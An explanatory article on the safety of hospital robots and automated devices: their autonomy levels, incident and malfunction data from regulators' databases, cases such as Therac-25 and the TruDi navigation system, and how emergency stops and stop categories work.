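# Safety governance for robots and automated devices in hospitals, and the authority to stop them

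## Robots and automated devices in hospitals

Hospitals use robots and other automated machines to operate on patients, carry medicines and specimens, infuse drugs, support breathing and deliver radiation. These are cyber-physical devices: their software reads sensors and controls a physical action. Some now use AI for part of their work. A software mistake in a pump or robot arm can physically affect the patient directly, whereas a clinician has a chance to catch a mistake in a computer-generated record summary before anyone acts on it. Hospitals therefore have to decide who may stop such a machine and work out what condition the patient will be in once it stops.

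A medical robot is one that its maker intends for a medical purpose and that regulators treat as a medical device. A service robot does useful non-industrial work, such as carrying supplies, and is not a medical device. Technical standards cover the two separately, although both may use the same corridor.

### What the machines do

Surgical robots cut, hold and stitch tissue. Surgeons perform more than a million robot-assisted operations a year, according to *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026). The dominant robot in chest surgery is the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of January 2026, describes it as a telemanipulator, meaning that the surgeon controls every movement of the instruments from a console. Other surgical robots follow a plan. *Levels of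 autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. The TSolution One drafts a plan from the patient's anatomy, then mills bone for a knee or hip operation while the surgeon watches. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete.

Delivery robots are mostly wheeled cabinets with locked compartments, and a few have an arm. They carry specimens, drugs, linen, meals and waste. Bed-moving robots push a heavier load. The one launched by the German company NEURA Robotics on 30 September 2026 moves only empty beds, according to the business news outlet PYMNTS. Patient-transfer robots lift or slide a person between bed, chair and stretcher. Nursing robots do smaller errands at the bedside. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes one in Italy, 1.2 metres tall, that fetches water for patients, shows them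 the way to their treatment and can stand in for a doctor working remotely.

A robotic ultrasound system holds the probe against the skin with a mechanical arm. The image depends on close contact, so the arm has to keep the pressure steady as the patient breathes and moves.

Closed-loop infusion pumps and ventilators stay where staff put them, and few people would call them robots, but they work on the same principle. The pump measures a signal from the body, such as blood glucose, and changes the drug rate to keep that signal near a target that a clinician has set. The ventilator does the same with pressure, volume or oxygen. Radiotherapy machines aim a beam at a tumour according to a plan. Stereotactic radiosurgery concentrates a destructive dose on a small target in the head. The machine delivers the dose while the clinician supervises, as *Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 review, explains.

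The newest arrivals are humanoids: general-purpose robots with two arms and usually two legs, which researchers are trying out in simulated and experimental surgery.

### One delivery from request to arrival

St. Joseph's Children's Hospital in Tampa, Florida, uses a delivery robot named Turbo Teddy, which is about three feet tall and looks like a dog. Some medicines, including chemotherapy, must not be shaken, so staff cannot send them through the hospital's tube system. Before the robot, a runner carried them from the pharmacy in the main hospital's basement to the children's day hospital, often waiting until there were several to take. The robot delivers them one at a time, making 10 to 20 runs a day, according to FOX 13 News' *Meet Turbo Teddy*.

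A trip begins when a nurse needs a drug for a patient. Pharmacy staff prepare it, lock it in the robot and enter the destination. From then on a delivery robot of this general type repeats a control loop many times a second:

1. Sense. Cameras, laser scanners and wheel counters supply data from which the software works out the robot's position on a stored map and detects whatever stands in its way.
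2. Plan. The software picks a route to the lift and, for the next few metres, a path around the obstacles.
3. Command. It converts that path into a speed for each wheel.
4. Move. The motors turn.
5. Check. The sensors measure where the robot actually went, and the difference from the plan feeds into the next round.

The delivery robot Turbo Teddy carries an electronic badge that opens secure doors, and it can call and ride the lift without help. When it arrives, a nurse unlocks the compartment, takes the drug and sends the robot back. The nurse also makes the final check that this is the right medicine for the right child.

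*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of clinical robots into five modules: sensing, planning, task execution, interaction and safe control. Interaction covers communication with people, such as a nurse's spoken instruction or the robot's alert that it needs help. Safe control keeps the robot within its limits, even if the planning module outputs an action that would exceed them.

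Any of these steps can run on fixed rules, such as "slow down if anything is closer than one metre", or on a learned model, which engineers fit to examples instead of writing line by line. Sensing is the obvious use for a learned model, because written rules can hardly distinguish a drip stand from a thin person in a camera image. In planning, a model can predict where a walking visitor will be in two seconds. Some recent designs give learned models a much larger role. Kernbach and colleagues describe a framework called *Hi Robot*, in which one model uses a spoken request and the camera view to break a task into sub-commands, and another turns those sub-commands into movement. Their hypothetical example is a surgeon who calls for more suction during heavy bleeding.

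When a learned model turns a sentence into the motion of a robot arm, nobody has written a rule that connects the two. An engineer can test a one-metre threshold at one metre, but she can test a learned model only on a sample of situations and hope that they resemble those on the ward. Wu and colleagues warn that reasoning errors may directly affect what the robot does unless human oversight and safety controls filter them, which is a good reason to keep the safety controls separate from the learned parts.

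### Degrees of autonomy

A machine's degree of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, divides autonomy into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A machine may do only some of these. The TSolution One, for example, generates a plan and executes it, but the surgeon decides whether to accept the plan and watches the cutting.

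Surgery has a simpler scale of six levels, from 0 to 5. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* attributes the scale to Yang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used a version that starts at Level 1 to classify 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | What the machine does | Robots in the FDA review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
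| 0, no autonomy | Nothing on its own | Outside the review's scale | None |
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Drafts a plan for the individual patient and carries it out after approval | 3 | TSolution One |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal intervention | 0 | None in the review; laser eye surgery, according to *Surgery 4.0* |
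| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no person involved | 0 | None |

The levels in the table are open to interpretation. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery and stereotactic radiosurgery, because the machine performs the step that alters tissue while the clinician only supervises. Lee and colleagues place a bone-milling robot at Level 3 because they give more weight to who decides, and the surgeon has to review the plan first. Both readings are defensible. But a hospital rule for "every Level 4 device" would cover the robot only on the first reading, so such a rule should name the function it is meant to govern.

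A robot's level of autonomy does not measure how dangerous it is. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure. A delivery robot that crosses a building alone is more autonomous, in the everyday sense, than a da Vinci instrument next to the aorta, but the surgical instrument can be more dangerous.

The review also found that only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying data from clinical testing at clearance. These included all three Level 3 robots, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The FDA submissions for two robots included machine-learning features. The makers of three more advertised such features on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention them. A hospital checking whether a robot contains a learned model may therefore find different information on the maker's website and in the FDA summary.

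In *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, Qin, Dang and colleagues (2026) ask who "closes the loop" for each part of a scan: finding the target, holding the pressure, judging the image, deciding that the scan is complete, and recovering from a failure. They use the term engineering autonomy for a robot's ability to keep its contact force within limits and follow a path flawlessly. A robot can do this and still have no reliable way to tell whether the image is good enough for a diagnosis. The same distinction would be useful outside ultrasound.

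### The people involved, and why a ward differs from a factory

Wu and colleagues count patients as active collaborators, because their consent, movement, language and tolerance determine whether something a robot can do is also appropriate. Doctors set the task, choose how much autonomy to allow the robot, and accept or reject what it proposes. Bedside staff, mainly nurses, technicians and therapists, position the patient, prepare instruments and notice discomfort that sensors do not detect.

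Clinical engineers and vendors work further from the bed. The clinical engineer is the hospital's own equipment specialist, who inspects and maintains the machines and examines them after a fault. The vendor supplies the machine and its software, and increasingly keeps ownership of the machine. PYMNTS reports that NEURA leases its bed robot for a fixed monthly fee. A hospital may therefore depend on a machine it does not own and software it cannot change.

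The remote supervisor, often a vendor employee, watches or directs the machine over a network. In remote-controlled ultrasound, this person is a physician at a console. According to Qin and colleagues, the commercial MELODY system still requires a physician on site to place the device roughly before the remote expert takes over. With so many people involved, Wu and colleagues want roles clear enough for the record to show who started a task, who approved an escalation, who stepped in and who remained accountable.

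Factories solved much of the robot safety problem by separating robots from people. The classic industrial robot works behind a fence, and the people who go near it are trained, alert and able to step back. Hardly any of this is true on a hospital ward. Patients who are sedated, in traction or on a ventilator cannot move away. Visitors are untrained, and some are small children. A robot can also harm a patient without touching them, by catching an infusion line. Stopping is the cautious response in most factories, but it can be the wrong one in a hospital corridor if the robot blocks a resuscitation team.

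Operating rooms have even less space, and Kernbach and colleagues note that it is often cluttered with cables and machines. They add that a robot there must also withstand fluids, electromagnetic interference and unstable communications.

The university hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec, is testing a delivery robot called THEO but has left patients, fragile material and urgent samples to its human porters. Samuel Lavoie, who heads internal transport there, says in Infobae's *Un hospital de Canadá incorpora un robot autónomo para agilizar los análisis* (2026) that accompanying a person is never just a matter of getting from one point to another, because the porter also observes, reassures, adapts and sometimes has to react fast.

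### What hospitals use in late 2026

Hospitals routinely use surgeon-controlled robots and, on a smaller scale, surgical robots that carry out an approved plan. Radiotherapy machines and ventilators that adjust their own output are established equipment. Delivery robots are now in daily use in a modest number of hospitals, and most of the news in 2026 is about these robots.

Diligent Robotics, a Texas company now owned by Serve Robotics, says its robot Moxi carries medicines and laboratory samples in more than 25 American hospitals. The company has begun to roll out a second version. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses Relay Robotics machines to move specimens, medications and equipment. Hancock Health in Indiana has extended its use of Arrive AI specimen robots to an outpatient facility. Salomone reports in *Autonomous robot dog delivers medications to children at St. Joseph's Children's Hospital*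 that Turbo Teddy, a robot in Tampa, will soon also serve the paediatric and paediatric cardiac intensive care units. This will extend its work from a day clinic to units where patients depend on lines and machines.

The Sherbrooke pilot started in April 2026. Between July and October, THEO drove its normal routes without samples, and the laboratory began using it to carry real ones only after that. One robot runs on selected routes, and the hospital plans to have four before the summer of 2027.

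Moscow has had six delivery robots in two hospitals since March. By early July they had covered more than 2,000 kilometres, carried over two tonnes and freed almost 3,000 hours of staff time, according to deputy mayor Anastasia Rakova, whose figures appear in Российская газета's *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (2026). The staff-time figure deserves some caution, because a person walking at four kilometres an hour would cover 2,000 kilometres in about 500 hours. Either the city is also counting many hours of waiting and handling, or its figure is too high.

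Hospital buildings also have to change to accommodate robots. Quirke (2026) reports in *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* that the lift manufacturer Schindler has refitted a Swiss hospital so that robots can more easily move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste.

Company projections should be considered separately from other evidence. NEURA projects that one bed robot can return more than 1,300 staff hours a year to patient care, or about three and a half hours every day. PYMNTS reported the figure only days after the robot went on the market. Serve Robotics expects to receive between $200,000 and $400,000 in revenue a year from each hospital that runs Moxi. Testimony from Hancock Health is more concrete but also comes through a vendor. In a news release from Arrive AI, a medical assistant said that she used to spend at least 90 minutes a day making 10 to 15 trips to the laboratory.

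Nursing robots are at an earlier stage. A Milan hospital is testing one called Alter-Ego, according to CR Hoy's *Hospital en Milán prueba un robot para apoyar a los sanitarios* (2026). In Germany, developers intend to convert an existing production robot, the Workerbot9, to support nurses and entertain patients, according to Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*.

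Remote-controlled robotic ultrasound systems are on sale, and physicians have used one, MELODY, to examine more than 300 patients. The autonomous systems in Qin and colleagues' review are still research projects, and some described as autonomous need a physician to choose the starting position or correct the probe. One thyroid scanner finds its target by itself, using a camera, force feedback and a learned search strategy. In experiments on human subjects, it showed the potential to match the image quality of manual scanning.

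### Humanoids and the 2026 proposal for operating rooms

Humanoid robots for surgery are still at the research stage, and a person has controlled them in the laboratory, animal and cadaver experiments so far. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a teleoperated humanoid carrying out keyhole surgery tasks in live pigs. Kernbach and colleagues review earlier work with the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. Under remote control, it held the camera during a sinus operation on a cadaver. It also squeezed a ventilation bag by remote control in tests, delivering a suitable volume of air in up to 93.3% of breaths, with steadier timing than human operators. These results show that a humanoid can physically handle equipment built for people, but not whether its software could do so without the operator.

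In July 2026 Kernbach and colleagues proposed introducing humanoid robots into the operating room in stages. Before any clinical use, a humanoid would have to pass laboratory tests of basic skills such as grasping and handing over objects, then show that it can use those skills in varied settings, then work in a realistic operating room with no patient in it. Humanoids would also be tested in homes and elderly care in parallel. In stage 1 in the hospital, they would clean and prepare the room between operations. In stage 2, they would move on to the work of circulating nurses (fetching supplies, adjusting equipment) and scrub nurses (passing sterile instruments to the surgeon). The proposal excludes high-risk surgical manoeuvres until all earlier stages have produced validated results.

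Kernbach and colleagues make a reasonable case for starting humanoids on support tasks away from the patient. Missing equipment, staff shortages and broken communication contribute to harm in surgery, and a robot that restocks shelves can fail without cutting anyone. But the robots' reported performance is still far from adequate. In the lower-risk settings the proposal cites, training raised success at placing objects from 32% to 71% and at sorting them from 57% to 78%. Misplacing about three instruments in ten would be unacceptable for a scrub nurse. Kernbach and colleagues also say that studies showing safety or better surgical outcomes with humanoids are lacking.

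Legged humanoids still commonly lose their balance, and a wheeled base would largely avoid the hazard of a fall beside an open abdomen. According to the proposal, stable wheeled platforms may suit early, well-defined jobs, but legs make a robot more versatile. In one teleoperated trial, the humanoid worked a foot pedal while handling instruments in an unmodified room.

The proposal would put a "humanoid manager", an experienced nurse, in charge of supervising several robots in parallel operating rooms, possibly from a central command centre or another hospital. This arrangement is modelled on anaesthesia, where one physician may supervise several rooms while a nurse anaesthetist stays with each patient. The comparison is limited because the physician supervises a qualified person in each room, whereas the humanoid manager would supervise a robot. Kernbach and colleagues do call for human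 override and a fallback to a safe state after a malfunction, and they identify loss of signal as a critical danger whenever the person in control is somewhere else.

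## What has gone wrong, and how much the records show

Hospital machines can fail in several ways besides losing signal. Most public evidence about these other failures comes from incident reports, and four terms help in reading them. A hazard is a condition that could hurt someone, such as a burr (a small rotating cutter) spinning beside a patient's thighbone. A malfunction is a machine's failure to work as designed. A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not, through luck or because somebody caught it. Harm is the injury itself.

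*Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) describes a case in which the burr came off its motor, kept spinning and damaged the femur. If the surgeon had pulled the tool clear in time, the same malfunction would have been a near miss. A robot that is working correctly can also cause harm by carrying out a wrong plan.

### How the machines fail

Rowe and Rowe read 140 reports on robots for joint replacement that the Australian regulator received between July 2012 and December 2025. Some involved mechanical failure, in which a part breaks, jams or comes loose. In one, a support chain fractured and a camera fell during the operation. Hardware problems were more prominent in American reports on robotic hip replacement. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) classed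 304 of 546 events as hardware failure during surgery.

Software failures can be harder to notice. One handheld knee robot is supposed to warn the surgeon when a planned cut would notch the front of the femur, which raises the risk of a later fracture. Between January and April 2025, the Australian regulator received 11 reports of this warning failing. In one case, the surgeon made an aggressive cut and then smoothed the bone by hand.

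Wrong perception means the machine has an incorrect picture of the patient or the room. A surgical robot has to match the bone in front of it to a stored model, a step called registration, and then track the bone as it moves. If the match is off by a few millimetres, the robot can make a precise cut in the wrong place. In one Australian report, the plan called for removing 9.5 millimetres of bone and the surgeon measured 13, although the robot's own check had passed. In eight of the 15 reports on an older navigation system, which displays positions but moves nothing, the result on the screen differed from the result in the patient and no error message appeared.

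Wrong instructions come from people. In one near miss, a surgical team found before cutting that a patient's scans had been assigned to the wrong side of the body.

In a poor handover, the person who takes over lacks the information, skill or time to do so safely. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyses an example from a heart or chest operation in which an electronic component failed and the robot entered an error state from which it could not recover. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The procedure became very long, the carbon dioxide that keeps the working space open escaped, and the patient was harmed. The paper lists the failed component and inadequate training for such errors among the causes.

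Network loss matters most for machines that rely on a remote supervisor or a distant server. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* reports that the delivery robot Moxi switches to the mobile phone network when a hospital's wi-fi is inadequate, which its maker has found to be common. ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, ranked unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among the year's ten leading health technology hazards. No robot appears on that list, although the ninth hazard is new technology that leads staff into unsafe ways of working. ECRI chooses the topics by expert review, so the ranking does not measure how often each problem occurs.

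Databases sort incidents into similar categories, but the sorting is unreliable. The 11 reports on the missing notch warning concerned one software fault but were filed under four different codes, including one under mechanical failure. A search of the software code alone would have found three. Methods for predicting failures have a related weakness. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), established hazard analysis techniques work well for broken components and physical processes but help less with software behaviour and human interaction.

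### Surgical robots in the FDA's database

The largest public collection of such reports is MAUDE, the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain events to it, and clinicians and patients may report voluntarily.

Alemzadeh and colleagues used a language-processing program to search 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 events involving surgical robots, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so about 0.6% led to a report. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports.

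Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 1,557 events. These usually required a search for the fragment, and 119 involved an injury. Electrical arcing and damaged instrument covers accounted for 1,111 events and 193 injuries. Another 1,078 events were classed as unintended operation of instruments, with 52 injuries and two deaths. This category includes movements the surgeon did not command, but also instruments that the robot failed to recognise or that did not work, so the total overstates how often a robot arm moved by itself.

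System errors were less common, at 536 events, but far more disruptive, and surgeons converted to another technique in 62% of them. In many of the 536 events, the robot's safety mechanism worked as intended. It detected a fault that the robot could not correct, and the team had to restart the robot or finish without it. Interrupting the operation still puts the patient at risk.

The reports of harm contain less information about causes. Of the 86 deaths up to 2012, reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. They gave no usable cause for the other 27. Of the 410 injury reports from the same years, 254 involved device malfunctions. Court cases give a different impression because patients sue over treatment as a whole. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues reviewed 61 American malpractice cases in *Medicolegal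 aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026) and concluded that most claims concerned human error. One exception, settled for $700,000, was a claim that linked a liver laceration to spontaneous movement of a robot arm.

The most recent large analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), covers 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when an estimated 15.9 million operations took place. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55 injuries and three deaths. Alemzadeh and colleagues had found a higher rate of 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 for the years from 2007. The two rates are hard to compare because reporting practices changed in between, and the newer estimate of operations is large enough that it probably covers the whole world, while the older one covered only the United States.

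Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had about 30 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi models and six times their reported death rate. The SP may be riskier, surgeons may use it on different patients, or its users may be more likely to report problems. Hsieh and Huang want registries that follow patients from the start, which could help tell these explanations apart.

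### The same robots in other data

Studies that begin with a known set of operations usually find more malfunctions than MAUDE does. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and estimated that 1.0% involved a malfunction and only 0.01% involved an injury caused by one. The manufacturer's logs are even more sensitive. According to Pham (2025), in *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety*, Paciotti also analysed Intuitive Surgical's data on 1.84 million operations worldwide in 2022 and found that 2.45% had at least one troubleshooting alert. An alert may be trivial, so this is an upper figure for technical trouble rather than a rate of failures that mattered.

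*Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, one of the smaller studies, covers 295 operations with a different robot, the Senhance. It reports malfunctions in 3.4% of cases and collisions in 7.8%. One patient had a bladder injury that the robot probably caused. Most of the collisions came from one site, where staff may have arranged the robot differently or been more careful to record collisions.

| Source | What it counted | Operations | Share of operations |
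|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | Malfunctions reported to MAUDE, 2000–2013 | 1.75 million | 0.46% |
| Hsieh and Huang | All MAUDE reports, 2015–2025 | 15.9 million (estimate) | 0.42% |
| Paciotti and colleagues | Malfunctions in 25 published studies | 3.3 million | 1.0% |
| Pham | Operations with a troubleshooting alert, 2022 | 1.84 million | 2.45% |
| *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* | Malfunctions recorded by the surgical teams | 295 | 3.4% |

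The gap is widest for abandoned operations. Hsieh and Huang found 2.1 per 100,000 operations in MAUDE, while the manufacturer's 2022 data show 70 per 100,000 (0.07%). The two sources cover different years and models and may define an abandoned operation differently, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap. Many abandoned operations are probably never reported to the FDA as abandoned. Serious injuries may be reported more completely, because the FDA monitors whether manufacturers report them.

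### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is the classic case of a machine that failed to detect its own fault, unlike a surgical robot that halts on a system error. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

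The software error that contributed to the Therac-25 deaths at the Tyler site was also present in an earlier model, the Therac-20. *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that block a dangerous action whatever the software commands, limited the consequences. The Therac-25 used software in place of such interlocks, so an error that had been a nuisance on the earlier machine could kill patients.

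Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual in that coding errors contributed to them. Most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where programmers correctly follow a specification that omits a situation that later occurs. Testing software against its specification cannot reveal such an omission. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still provide hardware backups, software often controls them.

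### TruDi before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The surgeon moves the instruments, so TruDi can cause harm only by misleading the surgeon. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. The new feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

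Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared FDA reports from before and after AI was added to the device. In the device's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunction and one of injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, all unconfirmed. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of an instrument. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, another had the base of the skull punctured by the surgeon, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

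Both stroke patients are suing in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It also said that no credible evidence connects the device or its AI to any injury.

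Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, roughly a ninefold increase in the yearly rate. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation did not change, and Reuters gives no number of operations for either period. The two strokes do not settle the question either, because the cases have the surgeon in common as well as the device. Still, repeated complaints of the same error, a misplaced instrument position, are a good reason to examine the software. Integra's reply is correct about what a report proves, but it does not explain the increase.

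Reuters also matched FDA reports to the agency's list of 1,357 authorised devices that use AI. It found at least 1,401 reports about these devices from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may concern AI errors or unrelated faults, such as a cracked casing or a flat battery.

### Delivery robots

Documented collisions, falls or blocked corridors involving delivery robots in hospitals are hard to find, but there is a clear case from a university campus. A Starship delivery robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction, ran into an employee and knocked her down, according to a police report that 404 Media obtained. It started to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. Starship's robot is not a hospital model, but a robot that did the same in a hospital corridor could hit a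 patient with a walking frame.

The scarcity of recorded hospital cases is weak evidence of safety, because MAUDE collects reports on medical devices and delivery robots are not medical devices. A collision that knocks over a nurse may be recorded on a workplace injury form instead, and an incident where a robot delays a bed in a corridor may not be recorded at all.

These robots have had many opportunities to cause harm. Hundreds of TUG robots work in more than 150 hospitals, according to figures from their maker, Aethon, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges. Aethon's *We are robo-makers* reports 185,527 deliveries by the robots of one customer, University Health. An injury count for those deliveries would be useful even if it were zero. When no events occur in *n* independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.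 Zero injuries at University Health would therefore put the rate below about 1.6 per 100,000 deliveries. Aethon gives no incident count, so the injury rate can't be estimated from its figures.

### What a count of reports leaves out

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many times the machine was used, which incident databases usually do not record. In Australia, the regulator received 26 reports on joint-replacement robots in 2023. Hospitals performed 20,876 robotic operations on bones and joints in the financial year ending in mid-2023, and 28,008 in the next. The rate is therefore 125 or 93 reports per 100,000 operations, depending on which year's operations are used. Both are defensible because calendar year 2023 overlaps both financial years.

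By 2025 the count had risen to 48 reports. The rate would have risen to 171 per 100,000 operations if the number of operations had stayed at 28,008, but fallen to 86, below either figure for 2023, if that number had doubled. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the robots had become more or less troublesome. Rowe and Rowe had figures for only those two financial years, and they declined to calculate rates.

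*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) covers 8,617 MAUDE reports on catheters that pull clots out of blood vessels. Lacking a count of operations, it divides events by years of reporting instead. The resulting rates can be used to rank types of failure against one another, but not to estimate a patient's risk. Even the ranking is uncertain, because some manufacturers report more readily than others.

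A report also does not prove a cause. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in one of them. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. An outsider cannot check the conclusion from the reports alone.

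Although under-reporting lowers the counts, other reporting habits can raise them. Seven of the 11 Australian reports on the notch warning arrived on one day, which suggests that the company filed them as a batch. MAUDE reports on surgical robots grew about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while operations grew tenfold. Alemzadeh and colleagues point to the manufacturer's new practice of reporting broken cables in 2012, and to public concern about robotic surgery in 2013. A hospital that sees a sudden rise in reports should therefore check whether reporting has changed before it attributes the rise to the machine.

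### ECRI's call for reports on AI

On 25 August 2026 ECRI announced that its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports on medical devices since 1972, would specifically collect errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. It asked US hospitals and clinicians to contribute. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which could supply some of the information on causes that MAUDE lacks. But the network relies on voluntary reports and has no count of how often each tool is used. ECRI notes that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient.

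ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are recollections from a small group, and ECRI does not explain in its announcement how it chose them. The large share who were unsure is a problem for any reporting scheme, because staff can report only errors they recognise.

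The survey contains little about machines that act physically. The AI tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, which draft notes from doctor-patient conversations, followed by decision support in electronic records and by clinical chatbots.

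## How a machine is stopped, and when stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine can end one danger but create another, as when a surgical robot halts on a system error during an operation. Whether a stop creates a new danger depends on how the machine comes to rest and what it was holding or delivering at the time.

### Pause, protective stop, emergency stop and power-off

A pause is an ordinary command that suspends a task so the machine can resume it later. A nurse might pause a delivery robot to let a bed past. The command usually goes through the same software that drives the robot, so it won't work if that software fails.

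A machine triggers a protective stop automatically when a sensor or limit indicates danger. ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, which covers industrial robots, gives the example of a sensor that detects someone's presence and signals the robot's controller through a dedicated safety input.

A person triggers an emergency stop with a dedicated control that overrides all other commands, usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Having both is useful because a person or a sensor may notice a hazard that the other misses.

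Power-off cuts the energy supply. People easily confuse it with an emergency stop because many emergency stops also cut power to the motors. *E-Stop*, by the industrial sensor maker Leuze, says that an emergency stop ends a dangerous movement, while "emergency off" shuts down a flow of energy. A controller can bring a motor safely to rest while the drive electronics still have voltage.

Cutting the electricity does not remove all the energy in a machine. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the parts of a robot that can store energy. A raised load stores energy too. Batteries are a further complication in hospitals. A pump with a battery keeps running when a nurse unplugs it, while unplugging a machine without one may turn off its alarm as well as its motor.

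### The three stop categories

To describe how a machine stops, engineers use IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), usually cited as IEC 60204-1. This standard covers the electrical equipment of machines in general. Its three stop categories differ in when power goes off to the actuators, the parts that produce motion, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders.

| Stop category | Power to the actuators | How the machine comes to rest |
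|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Uncontrolled, through mechanical brakes or friction |
| 1 | Stays on during braking, then goes off | Controlled |
| 2 | Stays on during braking and afterwards | Controlled, with power still available to hold position |

The stop category determines what path a robot arm takes as it stops. Universal Robots, which manufactures such arms, explains in its *Glossary* that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path until it is still. The difference matters when the arm is passing a patient's face, because somebody has had a chance to check the programmed path, but nobody has checked where the arm will go if each joint brakes separately.

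A category 0 stop is still useful when the controller may be faulty, because controlled braking depends on a working controller. Universal Robots reserves category 0 stops for cases where the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A category 2 stop, by contrast, leaves the motors powered, so a later fault could move the machine again.

There is no default stop category, and according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, a machine's risk assessment and function determine which categories it must offer. The manual on ManualsLib allows either category 0 or category 1 for both protective and emergency stops. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the words "emergency stop" what a robot will do when somebody presses the button, and it should ask the maker.

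### What ISO 13850 requires of an emergency stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for the emergency stop, ISO 13850. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the function be available at all times, and that it override everything else the machine is doing except other protective functions, such as those that release a trapped person. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and resetting must not by itself restart the machine.

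An emergency stop does not replace other safeguards. ISO calls it a "complementary protective measure", and the first edition of its standard, *Safety of machinery* (1996), described it as a backup, for instance when something else fails. A delivery robot with a red stop button on its lid still needs obstacle sensors. By the same reasoning, a hospital should not accept a robot with poor sensors just because a nurse will be nearby.

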